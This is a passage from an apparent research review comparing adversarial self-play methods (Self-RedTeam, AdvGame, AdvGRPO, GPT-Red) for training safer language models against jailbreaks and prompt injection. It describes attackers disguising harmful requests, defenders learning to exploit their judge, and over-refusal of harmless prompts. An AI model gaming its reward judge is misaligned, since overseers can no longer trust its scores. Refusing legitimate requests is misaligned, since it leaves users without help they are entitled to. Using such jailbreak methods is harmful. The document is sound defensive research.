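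The inner problem is harder for text because an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount, as they can a pixel, and a disguised request still has to ask for the same thing. A language model can write such disguises, and Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, used one to attack another. The attacking model wrote test questions and a classifier checked the replies, which uncovered tens of thousands of offensive replies from a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. Later that year, Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* released 38,961 attacks for other researchers to study.

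Developers usually trained an attacker against a fixed model, trained the model on the attacks that worked, and then repeated the process. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, call this inefficient and potentially unstable. The attacker spends each round exploiting weaknesses that the next repair will remove, and the defender always trains on attacks against its previous version.

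*Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (2023), an early attempt to treat the problem as a game, used a population of attackers over several rounds. The attackers tended to drop topics where they had little success and move to easier ones. This is useful because a defender trained against them would get the least practice where it was already strong, but the attackers might never learn to break the harder topics. The two methods below avoid this problem by giving the attacker a seed prompt and requiring it to keep the seed's aim.

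### Self-RedTeam's zero-sum game

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) removes the separate rounds. Its method, Self-RedTeam, uses self-play, in which one model plays both attacker and defender.

The seed prompts come from WildJailbreak, half of them harmful and half harmless. The model first rewrites a seed as an attack, then answers the rewritten prompt as the defender. Half of the seeds are not rewritten, so the defender also practises on plain requests. The classifier WildGuard labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal. Reinforcement learning then updates the model on its performance in both roles.

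The model writes a reasoning trace in each role, but the opponent never sees it and the trace's safety doesn't affect the rewards. Unlike AdvSafe's student, the defender gets a score but no explanation of the attack, so it has to work out what would have raised the score.

In the idealised version of the game, an attacker $\pi_A$ writes a prompt $y_A$, a defender $\pi_D$ writes an answer $y_D$, and a reward model $r_\phi$ scores the pair between −1 and 1. If $V(\pi_A, \pi_D)$ is the average score when the two strategies meet, the game is

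$$\min_{\pi_A}\;\max_{\pi_D}\;V(\pi_A,\pi_D).$$

The defender wants a high score and the attacker a low one. The game is zero-sum because one player's gain is always the other's loss. In the game as written, the attacker commits to a strategy first and the defender adapts. With a released model, the order is reversed, since the developer commits first and attackers adapt. In a finite zero-sum game whose players can randomise freely, both orders give the same result. Neural networks can't play every possible strategy, so for them the order might matter.

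### The safety theorem

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. Liu and colleagues prove that at an equilibrium $(\pi_A^*, \pi_D^*)$ the defender's answer to every prompt scores at least zero. The proof assumes that a refusal, which is safe but unhelpful, scores zero and that an unsafe answer scores −1.

1. The defender could switch to refusing everything, which would score 0. It can't gain by switching, so the equilibrium score is at least 0.
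2. The attacker could switch to sending $x$ every time. It can't gain by switching either, so the defender's score on $x$ is at least the equilibrium score.
3. The defender's answer to $x$ therefore scores at least 0.

In symbols,

$$0 = V(\pi_A^*, \text{refuse}) \;\le\; V(\pi_A^*, \pi_D^*) \;\le\; V(x, \pi_D^*) = r_\phi\big(x, \pi_D^*(x)\big).$$

Since unsafe answers score −1, the answer to $x$ must be safe, and this holds for any prompt $x$. Liu and colleagues use the same two switches in a proof by contradiction.

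In the theorem, "safe" means that the reward model scores the answer as safe, so the equilibrium defender may still give harmful answers that the reward model mistakes for safe ones.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee a useful model. Suppose the attacker always sends a request to which refusal is the best reply. A defender that refuses everything can't do better, and the attacker can't either, because every prompt scores 0. This is a Nash equilibrium and satisfies the theorem.

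The proof treats the defender as giving one fixed answer to each prompt, but language models sample their answers. With sampling, the same steps bound only the average score. If a helpful safe answer scores 1, a defender could give unsafe answers to $x$ half the time and still average 0.

The hardest condition to meet is the equilibrium itself. Liu and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't guarantee that training reaches one, and that reaching an exact one is hard. An approximate equilibrium could be good enough, because if neither player could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by switching, the steps above would give every answer a score of at least $-2\varepsilon$. But the limit on the attacker's gain has to hold for every prompt, including those the attacker would never write. The training penalises the model for moving far from its starting point, so its attacks stay close to ordinary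 text and are very unlikely to include optimised strings. If training converges, that shows only that this attacker has stopped finding better prompts.

### Extra rewards and the proof

In practice, the rewards include two terms that the theorem leaves out. Both roles earn a bonus for keeping to the required format, and the attacker earns another if its rewritten prompt keeps the seed prompt's label, harmful or harmless. These terms mean the game is no longer zero-sum, because the attacker's bonus does not lower the defender's reward.

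In an appendix, Liu and colleagues reinterpret the extra terms as limits on which strategies are allowed. For example, an attacker must be able to produce harmless prompts, and a defender must not refuse harmless requests. The remaining payoff is zero-sum, so they say that the theorem "applies verbatim" to the restricted game. Training can't enforce such limits exactly, so it uses penalties instead. They cite a standard result that the resulting error is bounded if the penalties are large enough, but they don't estimate the error for a language model.

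The proof doesn't carry over unchanged, though. It depends on a defender that refuses everything, which the new limits forbid, and an attacker that always sends the same prompt, which they may also forbid. The defender's half can be repaired by using a defender that refuses harmful requests and gives safe answers to harmless ones. That defender must distinguish the two kinds of request from the prompt alone, so the repaired proof assumes much of what the training is supposed to teach.

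### What the rewards teach

The defender's reward has two parts, one for whether its answer is harmless and one for whether it correctly chose to refuse or comply. Each part adds a fixed amount if so and subtracts that amount if not. With both amounts set to 1, refusing a harmful request earns 1 + 1 = 2, and fulfilling it earns −1 − 1 = −2. The table gives all the combinations, counting refusals as harmless.

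| Prompt, as labelled by the classifier | Refusal | Harmless answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| Harmless | 0 | +2 | 0 |

The first row makes harmless seeds necessary. If every prompt were harmful, a defender could earn the maximum of 2 each time by refusing everything, without reading the request. If a share $h$ of prompts is harmless, a defender that refuses everything earns $2(1-h)$ on average, while one that tells the requests apart still earns 2. With half the prompts harmless, learning the difference gains the defender one point on average. The attacker's bonus for keeping the seed's label maintains this mix, since otherwise the attacker could turn every harmless seed into a harmful request.

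The rewards also determine how cautious an uncertain defender should be. If the defender believes that a prompt is harmful with probability $p$, refusing earns $2p$ on average and fulfilling the request earns $-2p + 2(1-p) = 2 - 4p$, so refusing is better when $p$ is above one-third. This amounts to fixing $d$, the damage from harmful senders in the earlier comparison, at twice $b$, the benefit to honest ones, for every request. The defender should then be as cautious with a question about household chemicals as with one about nerve agents.

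In the example of the phishing email in a novel, a model might write the scene but keep the email vague. The classifier would probably label the prompt harmful and the answer harmless, so under the table's rewards this answer would earn 0, while a flat refusal would earn 2. Self-RedTeam therefore discourages the partial answers that threat comprehension sometimes calls for.

A harmful answer to a prompt labelled harmless also earns 0, because the penalty for harm cancels the reward for not refusing. So under the training rewards, a score of at least 0 doesn't show that an answer is safe, and the last step of the theorem fails for any attack that hides its aim from the classifier.

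The attacker has little reason to look for disguises that fool both the defender and the classifier. If its bonus for keeping the seed's label is also 1, it earns 2 + 1 = 3 when a prompt the classifier recognises as harmful gets a harmful answer. If the disguise fools the classifier too, it earns 0 − 1 = −1, the same as when the defender refuses a recognisably harmful prompt. The defender therefore trains mainly on disguises that the classifier sees through. AdvSafe has a similar limitation because V3.2 plays all four roles.

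### AdvGame: rewards that are not exact opposites

Paulus and colleagues argue that safety training is not naturally zero-sum. If the attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's, the attacker wins whenever the defender gives any kind of bad answer. It can win by provoking gibberish, which neither helps an honest user nor handles a harmful request well. An attacker that learns to do this stops searching for real jailbreaks, so the defender gets no practice against them.

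This objection is strongest when a judge grades the quality of answers. It is weaker for Self-RedTeam, which uses yes-or-no labels. If WildGuard labels gibberish as harmless and not a refusal, the attacker gains nothing from gibberish on harmless prompts, and gains less from it on harmful prompts than from a real harmful answer. Paulus and colleagues don't report a zero-sum version of their method, so the gibberish argument remains untested for that method.

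AdvGame uses separate models for the attacker and the defender. The defender should answer harmless requests and deflect harmful ones by engaging with the user and offering safe, related information. The attacker is rewarded when the defender instead deflects harmless requests or answers harmful ones.

| Seed prompt | The defender's answer should | A zero-sum attacker wants | AdvGame's attacker wants |
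|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Deflect | Any poor deflection, including gibberish | An answer that complies |
| Harmless | Comply | Any unhelpful answer, including gibberish | A deflection |

The attacker succeeds only if the defender mistakes one type of request for the other. Eliciting gibberish from the defender no longer counts as a success, because a gibberish response neither complies with the request nor deflects it.

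The rewards also give more credit to partial answers than Self-RedTeam's do. For harmful seeds, the judge's instructions assign a bare refusal 3 to 5 out of 10 and a constructive redirection 8 or more. One example answer, which declines to explain how to make explosives but describes in general terms why industry uses them under strict controls, gets a 9.

The judge is another language model, and it sees two answers side by side. Paulus and colleagues chose comparisons because language models are poor at giving consistent absolute scores but better at deciding which of two answers is preferable. Absolute scores are also easier to exploit. The judge still scores both answers, but it does so together, and the method uses only which score is higher.

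For each seed, training goes through the same steps:

1. The attacker writes two versions of the seed, and the judge rejects any version that no longer asks for the same thing.
2. The defender writes two answers to each remaining version, without seeing the seed or knowing whether it is harmful.
3. The judge picks the better answer to each version, which gives the defender a winner and a loser to learn from.
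4. The judge compares the two winning answers by the attacker's standard, which gives the attacker a winning and a losing version.

Suppose the seed asks for a phishing email, and the attacker hides that request in two different stories. The defender answers each story twice. Its better answer to the first story keeps the email vague, but both of its answers to the second contain a working email, so the second story wins for the attacker. Because the comparison uses the defender's better answer to each story, an attack gets no credit if it succeeds against only one of the two answers.

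Both models learn from these pairs with direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the winner relative to the loser. For an attack $x$, a winning answer $y_w$ and a losing answer $y_l$, the defender's loss is

$$\log\!\Big(1+e^{-\beta\,[g(y_w)-g(y_l)]}\Big),\qquad g(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the defender in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model it started from, and $\beta$ is 0.1. At the start the two are identical, so $g$ is 0 for both answers and the loss is about 0.69. If training makes the winner 100 times more probable and leaves the loser alone, the loss falls to about 0.49. The attacker's loss has the same form, with two versions of the seed in place of the two answers. A variant called AdvGame-IPO replaces the logarithmic loss with a squared error.

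### Why an ideal defender would not need the attacker

Paulus and colleagues also claim that their game has a unique equilibrium. The argument assumes an idealised model that can store a separate set of answer probabilities for each prompt. Each model also pays a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for moving away from its starting point. For a prompt $x$ made from seed $s$ of class $c$ (harmful or harmless), the best defender is

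$$\pi^*(y\mid c,s,x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(R_{\text{def}}(c,s,x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $R_{\text{def}}$ is the defender's reward. The formula makes well-rewarded answers more probable, but no answer's probability ever reaches zero. The equilibrium therefore doesn't come with a guarantee like Self-RedTeam's, though it can make harmful answers extremely rare. If the judge prefers a deflection to a harmful answer 73% of the time, the reward gap is 1, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the odds of the harmful answer fall by a factor of about $e^{10}$, or 22,000.

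The formula also doesn't contain the attacker. The best answer to a prompt doesn't depend on how often it is sent, so an ideal defender would be equally good whether it trained against a strong attacker, a weak one or a random list of all possible prompts. On this account, co-training helps only because real training covers very few prompts. Self-RedTeam draws on 26,000 seeds, and the model has to generalise from those to everything else. The attacker's job is to choose the prompts the defender will learn most from.

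There is a second reason why the attacker matters, which follows from the symbols $c$ and $s$ in the formula. The best answer depends on the seed, but the defender sees only $x$. Paulus and colleagues acknowledge that it has to infer the rest from the prompt. Sometimes it can't, because two different seeds can lead to the same words, as when a chemistry teacher and someone planning to hurt people ask the same question. The best a defender can then do is weigh the possibilities by how often each one occurs:

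$$P(\text{harmful}\mid x)=\frac{P(\text{harmful})\,\rho(x\mid \text{harmful})}{P(\text{harmful})\,\rho(x\mid \text{harmful})+P(\text{harmless})\,\rho(x\mid \text{harmless})},$$

where $\rho$ is the attacker's probability of writing $x$ from a seed of each class. This does depend on the attacker. Suppose that a certain question comes from a harmful seed 25% of the time. Under Self-RedTeam's rewards the defender should answer it, since 25% is below one-third. If the attacker starts to write it twice as often for harmful seeds, the share rises to 40% and the defender should refuse.

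The game can therefore teach the wrong answer to an ambiguous question. Half of Self-RedTeam's seeds are harmful, but among real users who ask which household products are dangerous to mix, the share who plan harm is surely far smaller. A defender that perfectly learned the game's proportion of harmful requests would refuse too many of these users.

### One shared model or two separate ones

Self-RedTeam uses one set of weights for both players, mainly because two models would need about twice the memory, which many researchers don't have. Liu and colleagues trained each Self-RedTeam model on four GPUs, usually in two to four hours, while AdvGame's runs used 16 GPUs of the same type for up to 48 hours. AdvGame also generates more text for each seed, so using separate models explains only part of the difference. The other argument for sharing weights is that a model attacking itself should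 find its own weaknesses, whereas one trained against an outside attacker may adapt to that attacker's typical attacks.

The two players' rewards in a zero-sum game always add up to zero, so a shared model can't learn from their sum. Self-RedTeam applies each role's reward only to the text written in that role and normalises the two roles separately, which Liu and colleagues found critical. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) also trains one shared model in a zero-sum game, with a weight that balances the two rewards. It argues that the opposition between the roles stabilises training, since they can't both improve their scores by some trick.

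Paulus and colleagues object that sharing one model between attacker and defender entangles their aims and can lead to useless outcomes, such as an attacker that refuses to attack. This happened in Self-RedTeam's own experiments, where the Llama 3.1 attacker refused 25.27% of its rewriting tasks. The Qwen models refused at most 0.11%, so the problem depends on the starting model. Sharing can't be the only cause, because Paulus and colleagues also found that the standard Llama model refused to write attacks. They used a version with its safety training removed as the attacker and kept the standard model as the defender. That solution doesn't work with a shared model, because removing the attacker's safety training removes the defender's too.

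They also argue that a model able to write harmful attacks when suitably instructed is bound to be unsafe as a defender. This is too strong, since writing a disguised request for a phishing email is different from writing the email. But the finished model keeps its skill as an attacker, and anyone who knows the attacker's instructions could try to use that skill. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend extra safeguards, including restricted access to the weights and a classifier that monitors the model's output.

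Sharing weights also makes the theorem less applicable to Self-RedTeam. The proof assumes the attacker can change its strategy while the defender stays the same. But when they share weights, an update to one role can change the other, so training can settle at a point where neither role improves even though two independent players still could.

*Reflections and Fragments* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether the attacker and defender roles interfere with each other. It describes the conflict as structural, but acknowledges that its measurements don't show the two roles' updates systematically opposing each other. The paper uses cosine similarity to compare the updates that each role would make to shared weights, where −1 would mean exactly opposite updates. The average over 500 games was −0.008, a statistically clear but tiny difference from zero. The measurements come from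 one checkpoint of one model whose roles had trained separately, so a model trained by self-play from the start might behave differently.

Separate models also give researchers more choice of opponent. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), using an attacker larger than the defender made the defender more robust. *GPT-Red* (2026) trains its attacker against several defenders because training against only one led to less varied attacks. The paper calls this self-play, although the attacker and defenders are different models.

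A compromise is to share most of the weights and give each role its own LoRA correction, as *Reflections and Fragments* does. This avoids storing a second full model and guarantees that neither role's updates overwrite the other's. It is still unclear whether this is better than full sharing, because neither Self-RedTeam nor AdvGame compares the same game with and without shared weights. Even the version of AdvGame closest to Self-RedTeam differs from it in both rewards and weight sharing.

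## What training against a changing attacker adds

Co-training takes more computation than ordinary safety training, so it is worthwhile only if it makes a defender safer than methods that need less computation. Liu and colleagues compared Self-RedTeam with one such method, training on a fixed list of prompts. Paulus and colleagues compared AdvGame with another, training against an attacker that never improves. Both teams trained ordinary instruction-tuned chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Large reasoning models may respond differently, and the main evidence about them comes from OpenAI's *GPT-Red*.

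### Self-play against a fixed list of prompts

Liu and colleagues trained five models with Self-RedTeam: three sizes of Qwen2.5, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and an "abliterated" version of that Llama model, with its refusals removed. All five became much safer. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's rate of harmful answers fell from 74.2% to 37.2% on WildJailbreak's disguised prompts and from 13.1% to 6.4% on ready-made HarmBench attacks. The paper's headline claim, that safety improves by up to 95%, seems to refer to the plain requests in another benchmark, WildGuardTest. Llama's rate on those fell from 6.3% to 0.3%, which is a large relative drop from an already low rate.

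To find out how much of this came from self-play, Liu and colleagues also trained "defender-only" versions with the same reinforcement learning but no attacker, so the defender answered the seed prompts as written. Both versions in the table also trained on 30,000 examples of the model's own ordinary answers, to preserve its quality as a chat assistant. The middle columns give the percentage of answers to WildJailbreak's disguised harmful prompts that were harmful. The last two give $d'$, which measures how well a model tells harmful prompts from harmless ones, calculated from the published rates on WildJailbreak's disguised harmful and harmless prompts.

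| Model | Untrained | Defender-only | Self-play | $d'$, defender-only | $d'$, self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.6 | 65.5 | 53.9 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4 | 56.6 | 48.9 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.2 | 50.5 | 37.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 | 25.9 | 21.4 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, abliterated | 99.1 | 43.2 | 24.0 | 1.4 | 1.6 |

Self-play beat the fixed list on every model. On the 14-billion-parameter model, the fixed list gave 24 of the 37 points of improvement and self-play added the other 13. On Llama, the fixed list gave 42 points and self-play added only 4.5.

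Even these gains may not come from the attacker's ability to adapt. The fixed list contains only plain requests, so only the self-play defender practised on disguised prompts. It also had 50% more training examples, because the attacker's prompts were added to the seeds. Any collection of disguised prompts might have had a similar effect. WildJailbreak includes a large one, but Liu and colleagues didn't train a defender on it for comparison.

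Self-play's advantage also disappears on DAN, a set of human-written jailbreaks. The 14-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to 10.4% of these prompts after defender-only training and 10.6% after self-play. Self-play did worse on four of the five models, by less than a percentage point each time, and better only on the abliterated one. The training seeds came from WildJailbreak, so self-play helped most on the test most similar to its training.

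The extra chat examples explain part of this. Without them, self-play lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's rate to 27.2% on WildJailbreak and 4.0% on DAN, compared with 51.4% and 12.2% for defender-only training. But the model also became a much worse assistant. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, where a judge compares a model's answers with those of a strong reference model, fell from 36.9% to 21.0%. Adding the chat examples brought the win rate back to 38.1% but reversed much of self-play's safety gain.

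Both kinds of training raised $d'$, which measures how well a model tells harmful prompts from harmless ones (Qwen2.5-7B started at 1.3), but self-play raised it no more than the fixed list did. On the 14-billion-parameter model, self-play cut harmful answers by 13 points and raised refusals of harmless prompts from 1.2% to 3.1%. We would expect these results if the remaining gain came mainly from the model becoming quicker to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak. The $d'$ calculation treats every answer that isn't harmful as a refusal, and refusals of harmless prompts are so rare that a few prompts could change $d'$ noticeably. Still, the pattern is much the same across five models.

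### What freezing the attacker changes

AdvGame's experiments separate the effect of practice on disguised prompts from the effect of the attacker's improvement. Paulus and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with the full method and then with one part changed at a time. In the frozen-attacker version, the attacker learned to write its prompts in the required format but not to make them more successful. The table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4o judged harmful.

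| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 |
| Full method | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| Frozen attacker | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| Judge scores one answer at a time | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| No model averaging | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |

With a frozen attacker, the rate on WildJailbreak still fell by 53 points, compared with 61 for the full method. Training the attacker as well roughly halved the remaining rate, from 16.6% to 8.5%, and cut the rate on DAN by about a third, but made almost no difference on HarmBench. Most of the safety gain therefore came from practice against disguised prompts, with less from the attacker's improvement.

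Two plainer parts of the recipe mattered more. One is the use of a judge that compares answers in pairs. When the judge instead scored each answer separately, the rate on WildJailbreak rose to 30.8%, even though training scores looked better. Paulus and colleagues think the models had learned to exploit the judge. They saw a similar pattern when they replaced the 32-billion-parameter judge with a 7-billion-parameter one, which gave higher rewards.

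The full method also uses model averaging, in which the training prompts and answers come from copies of the two models whose weights are running averages. These copies change more smoothly than the models themselves. Without averaging, each model can change too much in response to the other's latest update. Removing it undid two-thirds of the improvement on WildJailbreak.

The 8-point effect of training the attacker may also be partly chance, because Paulus and colleagues give a single result for each version. *Learning to Attack and Defend*, a Microsoft paper, reports co-training runs repeated with three random seeds. Across seeds, the rate of harmful answers on WildJailbreak had a standard deviation of 5.4 points for the full method and up to 16.9 for reduced versions. If AdvGame's results vary as much, one run per version can't establish an 8-point difference. The effects of the judge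 and the averaging are much larger, so they are less likely to be chance. The frozen-attacker results also leave out refusals of harmless prompts, so the better-trained attacker may just have made the defender more cautious.

The Microsoft experiments are further evidence that the attacker's strength matters. Their method, AdvGRPO, first trains only the attacker, against GPT-4.1, and then alternates between training the attacker and the defender. With the same Qwen2.5-7B defender, replacing a 7-billion-parameter attacker with a 14-billion-parameter one lowered the defender's rate of harmful answers from 8.1% to 4.7% on HarmBench and from 31.7% to 21.2% on WildJailbreak, but only from 25.7% to 24.0% on DAN.

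Skipping the attacker's early training raised the WildJailbreak rate from 21.8% to 32.1% on average, though that difference is about as large as its standard error. This could be because GRPO, the method DeepSeek used to train R1, learns by comparing attempts at the same prompt. If the attacker is so weak that the defender resists the attack in every attempt, the attempts all score alike and the defender learns nothing from them.

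The two teams got different results with GRPO. Paulus and colleagues found it unstable, and their GRPO version of AdvGame gave harmful answers to 22.3% of WildJailbreak's prompts. The Microsoft runs were stable, and stayed stable when the researchers removed the attacker's head start, the longer turns between the two players' updates, or the step that puts each kind of reward on the same scale before adding them. Each removal made the defender less safe on average, but the instability may have come from other details of AdvGame's set-up.

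### Whether the attacks stay varied

Once an attacker finds a trick that works, it has little incentive to find another, and a defender trained against it learns to resist only that trick. Liu and colleagues tested whether self-play prevents this. They compared the self-play attacker with one trained against a fixed defender, using GPT-4o to sort about 250 attacks from each into 35 known tactics.

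The attacker trained alone used the same tactic, wrapping the request in a detailed context, in 86.3% of its attacks. The self-play attacker's most common tactic accounted for 29.8%. To summarise the whole distribution, Liu and colleagues calculated an effective number of tactics from the share $p_i$ of attacks that use each one:

$$2^{H}, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

An attacker that always used one tactic would score 1, and one that split its attacks evenly among five would score 5. The self-play attacker scored 4.6, and the attacker trained alone scored 1.9. The gap was narrower when Liu and colleagues counted only attacks built from harmless seeds, at about 4.9 against 3.3.

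Self-play clearly prevented a collapse, but its attacks were still not very varied, since three of the 35 tactics made up 82% of them. They were also only slightly more varied than the untrained model's attacks. On a measure of how much the attacks differ in meaning, the abliterated Llama model scored 0.832 before training and 0.863 after self-play with chat examples, a 3.7% increase.

Liu and colleagues also argue that the attacks are new, because the untrained model's perplexity on them (a measure of how unexpected the text is) was 24.74, compared with a reference value of 8.62. The main text says 8.62 is for the attacker trained alone, but the appendix says it is for the untrained model's own attacks. A model's perplexity on its own text is usually low, so if the appendix is right, the gap shows that the trained attacker writes differently from the untrained one, but not that self-play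 finds newer attacks than solo training does. Perplexity can also rise because the text has become odd.

Co-training doesn't guarantee variety either. AdvGRPO's attacker settled on a narrow set of framings even though its defender kept changing. The researchers tried two ways to keep the attacker's wording from becoming too predictable. One helped slightly but was hard to tune, and the other varied the wording but left the dominant strategy in place. They suggest rewarding the attacker for using strategies it hasn't used recently, and they suspect that its narrowness explains the defender's weakness on DAN. Self-RedTeam makes that explanation less certain, because its attacks were more varied, yet it had no advantage over a fixed list on DAN when the chat examples were included.

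### One trained model, two sets of scores

Paulus and colleagues tested the Qwen2.5-7B model that Liu and colleagues had trained with Self-RedTeam. The table gives both teams' results for that model in percent. The first four rows are rates of harmful answers, and the last is the share of XSTest's harmless prompts that the model helped with.

| Benchmark | Liu and colleagues: before | Liu and colleagues: after | Paulus and colleagues: before | Paulus and colleagues: after |
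|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, ready-made attacks | 27.8 | 16.1 | 31.6 | 16.8 |
| WildGuardTest, disguised | 30.3 | 17.9 | 38.6 | 22.0 |
| WildJailbreak, disguised | 86.4 | 48.9 | 69.6 | 41.1 |
| DAN | 39.0 | 22.2 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| XSTest, harmless | 94.8 | 96.0 | 82.4 | 82.8 |

Both teams tested the same untrained model, so the 17-point gap between its two WildJailbreak scores must come from how they tested it. Both used a test suite from the Allen Institute for AI, but Paulus and colleagues replaced its judge with GPT-4o and asked whether an answer was harmful instead of whether it was a refusal. A judge that checks only for refusals counts a safe answer that engages with the user as a successful attack. That would inflate the attack success rates of models that deflect, as AdvGame trains its defender to do.

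When GPT-4o judged the answers, most of Self-RedTeam's improvement remained, but the gain on DAN disappeared. A second judge is useful because the classifier WildGuard supplied the training rewards, and a model can learn to satisfy its judge without becoming safer. Liu and colleagues give their own evidence that this didn't happen. A model trained with a different classifier, Qwen3Guard, still did well when judged by WildGuard, with a rate of 44.1% on WildJailbreak compared with 48.9% for the model trained with WildGuard. They also cite DAN and XSTest because these come with predefined labels, but those labels describe the prompts, and the answers still need a judge. The GPT-4o results are more convincing, and they suggest that the gain on DAN depended on the judge.

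Problems like this get worse when researchers copy scores from one paper into another. *Learning to Attack and Defend* takes its scores for Self-RedTeam and AdvGame from Paulus and colleagues but runs its own test of the untrained model. In that test, untrained Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 18.8% of HarmBench's prompts, so Self-RedTeam's copied score of 16.8% looks like an improvement of 2 points. In the tests that produced the 16.8%, the improvement was almost 15 points.

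The comparison also makes AdvGRPO look better on over-refusal than it should. The defender trained against the smaller attacker helped with 95.6% of XSTest's harmless prompts, while the copied figure for AdvGame was 81.2%. But the untrained model scored 95.6% in the Microsoft tests and 82.4% in those by Paulus and colleagues, so neither method changed the score much. Relative to the untrained model in each set of tests, AdvGame cut harmful answers on WildJailbreak by 88%, and AdvGRPO with the larger attacker cut them by 75%.

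### Harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks

Results on XSTest suggest that co-training doesn't cause over-refusal. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Self-RedTeam slightly raised the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the models helped with, except for the abliterated model, whose share fell from 98.8% to 92.0%. But AdvGame had very different effects on its two defenders on WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, which, unlike XSTest's, resemble jailbreaks.

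| Model, as tested by Paulus and colleagues | WildJailbreak, harmful answers (%) | WildJailbreak, harmless prompts helped (%) | XSTest, harmless prompts helped (%) | $d'$ on WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Self-RedTeam | 41.1 | 98.4 | 82.8 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AdvGame | 8.5 | 94.4 | 81.2 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 58.6 | 98.8 | 84.4 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Self-RedTeam | 11.5 | 72.8 | 75.6 | 1.8 |
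| Llama 3.1 8B, AdvGame | 6.4 | 69.9 | 88.0 | 2.0 |

After training, AdvGame's Qwen defender gave very few harmful answers and still helped with nearly all the harmless prompts. It also told harmful prompts from harmless ones better than Self-RedTeam's defender did. The Llama defender's rate of harmful answers fell just as far, but it stopped helping with 29% of the harmless prompts that it used to answer. Its $d'$ didn't change, so on this benchmark, training made the Llama model more likely to refuse jailbreak-like prompts but no better at telling which ones were harmful. XSTest results alone would have suggested an improvement.

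Paulus and colleagues attribute the difference to the attackers. The attacker has to write harmless prompts that the defender wrongly refuses. This is hard, and they think their Llama attacker was too weak to find many such prompts, so the defender had too little practice at helping with them. They point out that Self-RedTeam also did worse on Llama. The simplest test of this explanation would be to train the Llama defender against the Qwen attacker, which they don't report. They suggest adding varied harmless prompts structured like jailbreaks to the training data, but they left these out to keep the experiment about the attacker and defender.

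AdvGRPO's results fit this explanation. Its attacker rewrites only harmful requests, so its defender never practises on disguised harmless ones and learns from a strong attacker to treat disguise as a sign of harm. Training against the stronger attacker made the defender safer, but the share of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts that it helped with fell from 95.6% to 88.8%.

Liu and colleagues' own Llama model did much better than the copy in the table, helping with 93.6% of the harmless prompts. Paulus and colleagues had to train their copy using the published code, and its AlpacaEval win rate fell from 29.9% to 13.1%, while the original's fell only from 24.7% to 21.4%. A difference in how the copy used the chat examples could explain both gaps, but the two papers don't show whether it does.

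Private reasoning greatly reduced Llama's over-refusal. When Liu and colleagues removed the players' hidden reasoning traces, the Llama model helped with only 52.8% of the harmless prompts, compared with 85.2% when it was trained with reasoning. Neither version included chat examples. The full method, which included both reasoning and chat examples, reached 93.6%. Reasoning also raised harmful answers on WildJailbreak from 2.4% to 14.0%, and $d'$ was about 2.1 either way. So reasoning seems to have made the model less quick to refuse without making it much better at distinguishing harmful from harmless prompts.

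On Qwen2.5-14B, the share of harmless prompts the model helped with changed by less than a percentage point when the reasoning was removed. In AdvGame, only the attacker reasons before writing, and training against an attacker that did not reason produced a slightly better defender. Neither result shows that reasoning helps a defender understand an attack.

A low attack success rate can easily hide over-refusal in other defences. LLM-LAT trains a model to withstand disturbances to its internal activations instead of attacks in its prompts. Liu and colleagues found that after this training, Llama 3.1 gave almost no harmful answers to plain requests, but it helped with only 0.4% of XSTest's harmless prompts, down from 92.4%. Oddly, it still helped with 82.4% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts.

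Paulus and colleagues tested a published LLM-LAT model built on the slightly older Llama 3, and it helped with 62.0% of XSTest's harmless prompts. The near-total collapse was therefore probably specific to one training run and one base model, although both results show serious over-refusal. They also tested LifelongSA, which trains an attacker and a defender by freezing one while it updates the other. Its defender gave harmful answers to 0.1% of WildJailbreak's harmful prompts but helped with only 11.2% of the harmless ones.

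### Co-training at scale with reasoning models

The Microsoft researchers used a reasoning model, Qwen3.5-9B, only as an attacker. At first its success rate was close to zero, because its reasoning identified what it was writing as an attack and it held back. Rewarding it during training for staying on task raised its success rate against GPT-4.1 to 71–79% with a single message. The researchers then trained defenders only against attackers that don't reason.

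OpenAI's *GPT-Red* starts both the attacker and the defender from strong reasoning models. It covers jailbreaks but concentrates on prompt injection, in which text that a model reads while working, such as an email or a web page, contains instructions from someone other than the user. The attacker can edit one such piece of text, and it tests drafts on the defender before submitting a final version. The defender is rewarded for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task, so it has a reason not to refuse everything.

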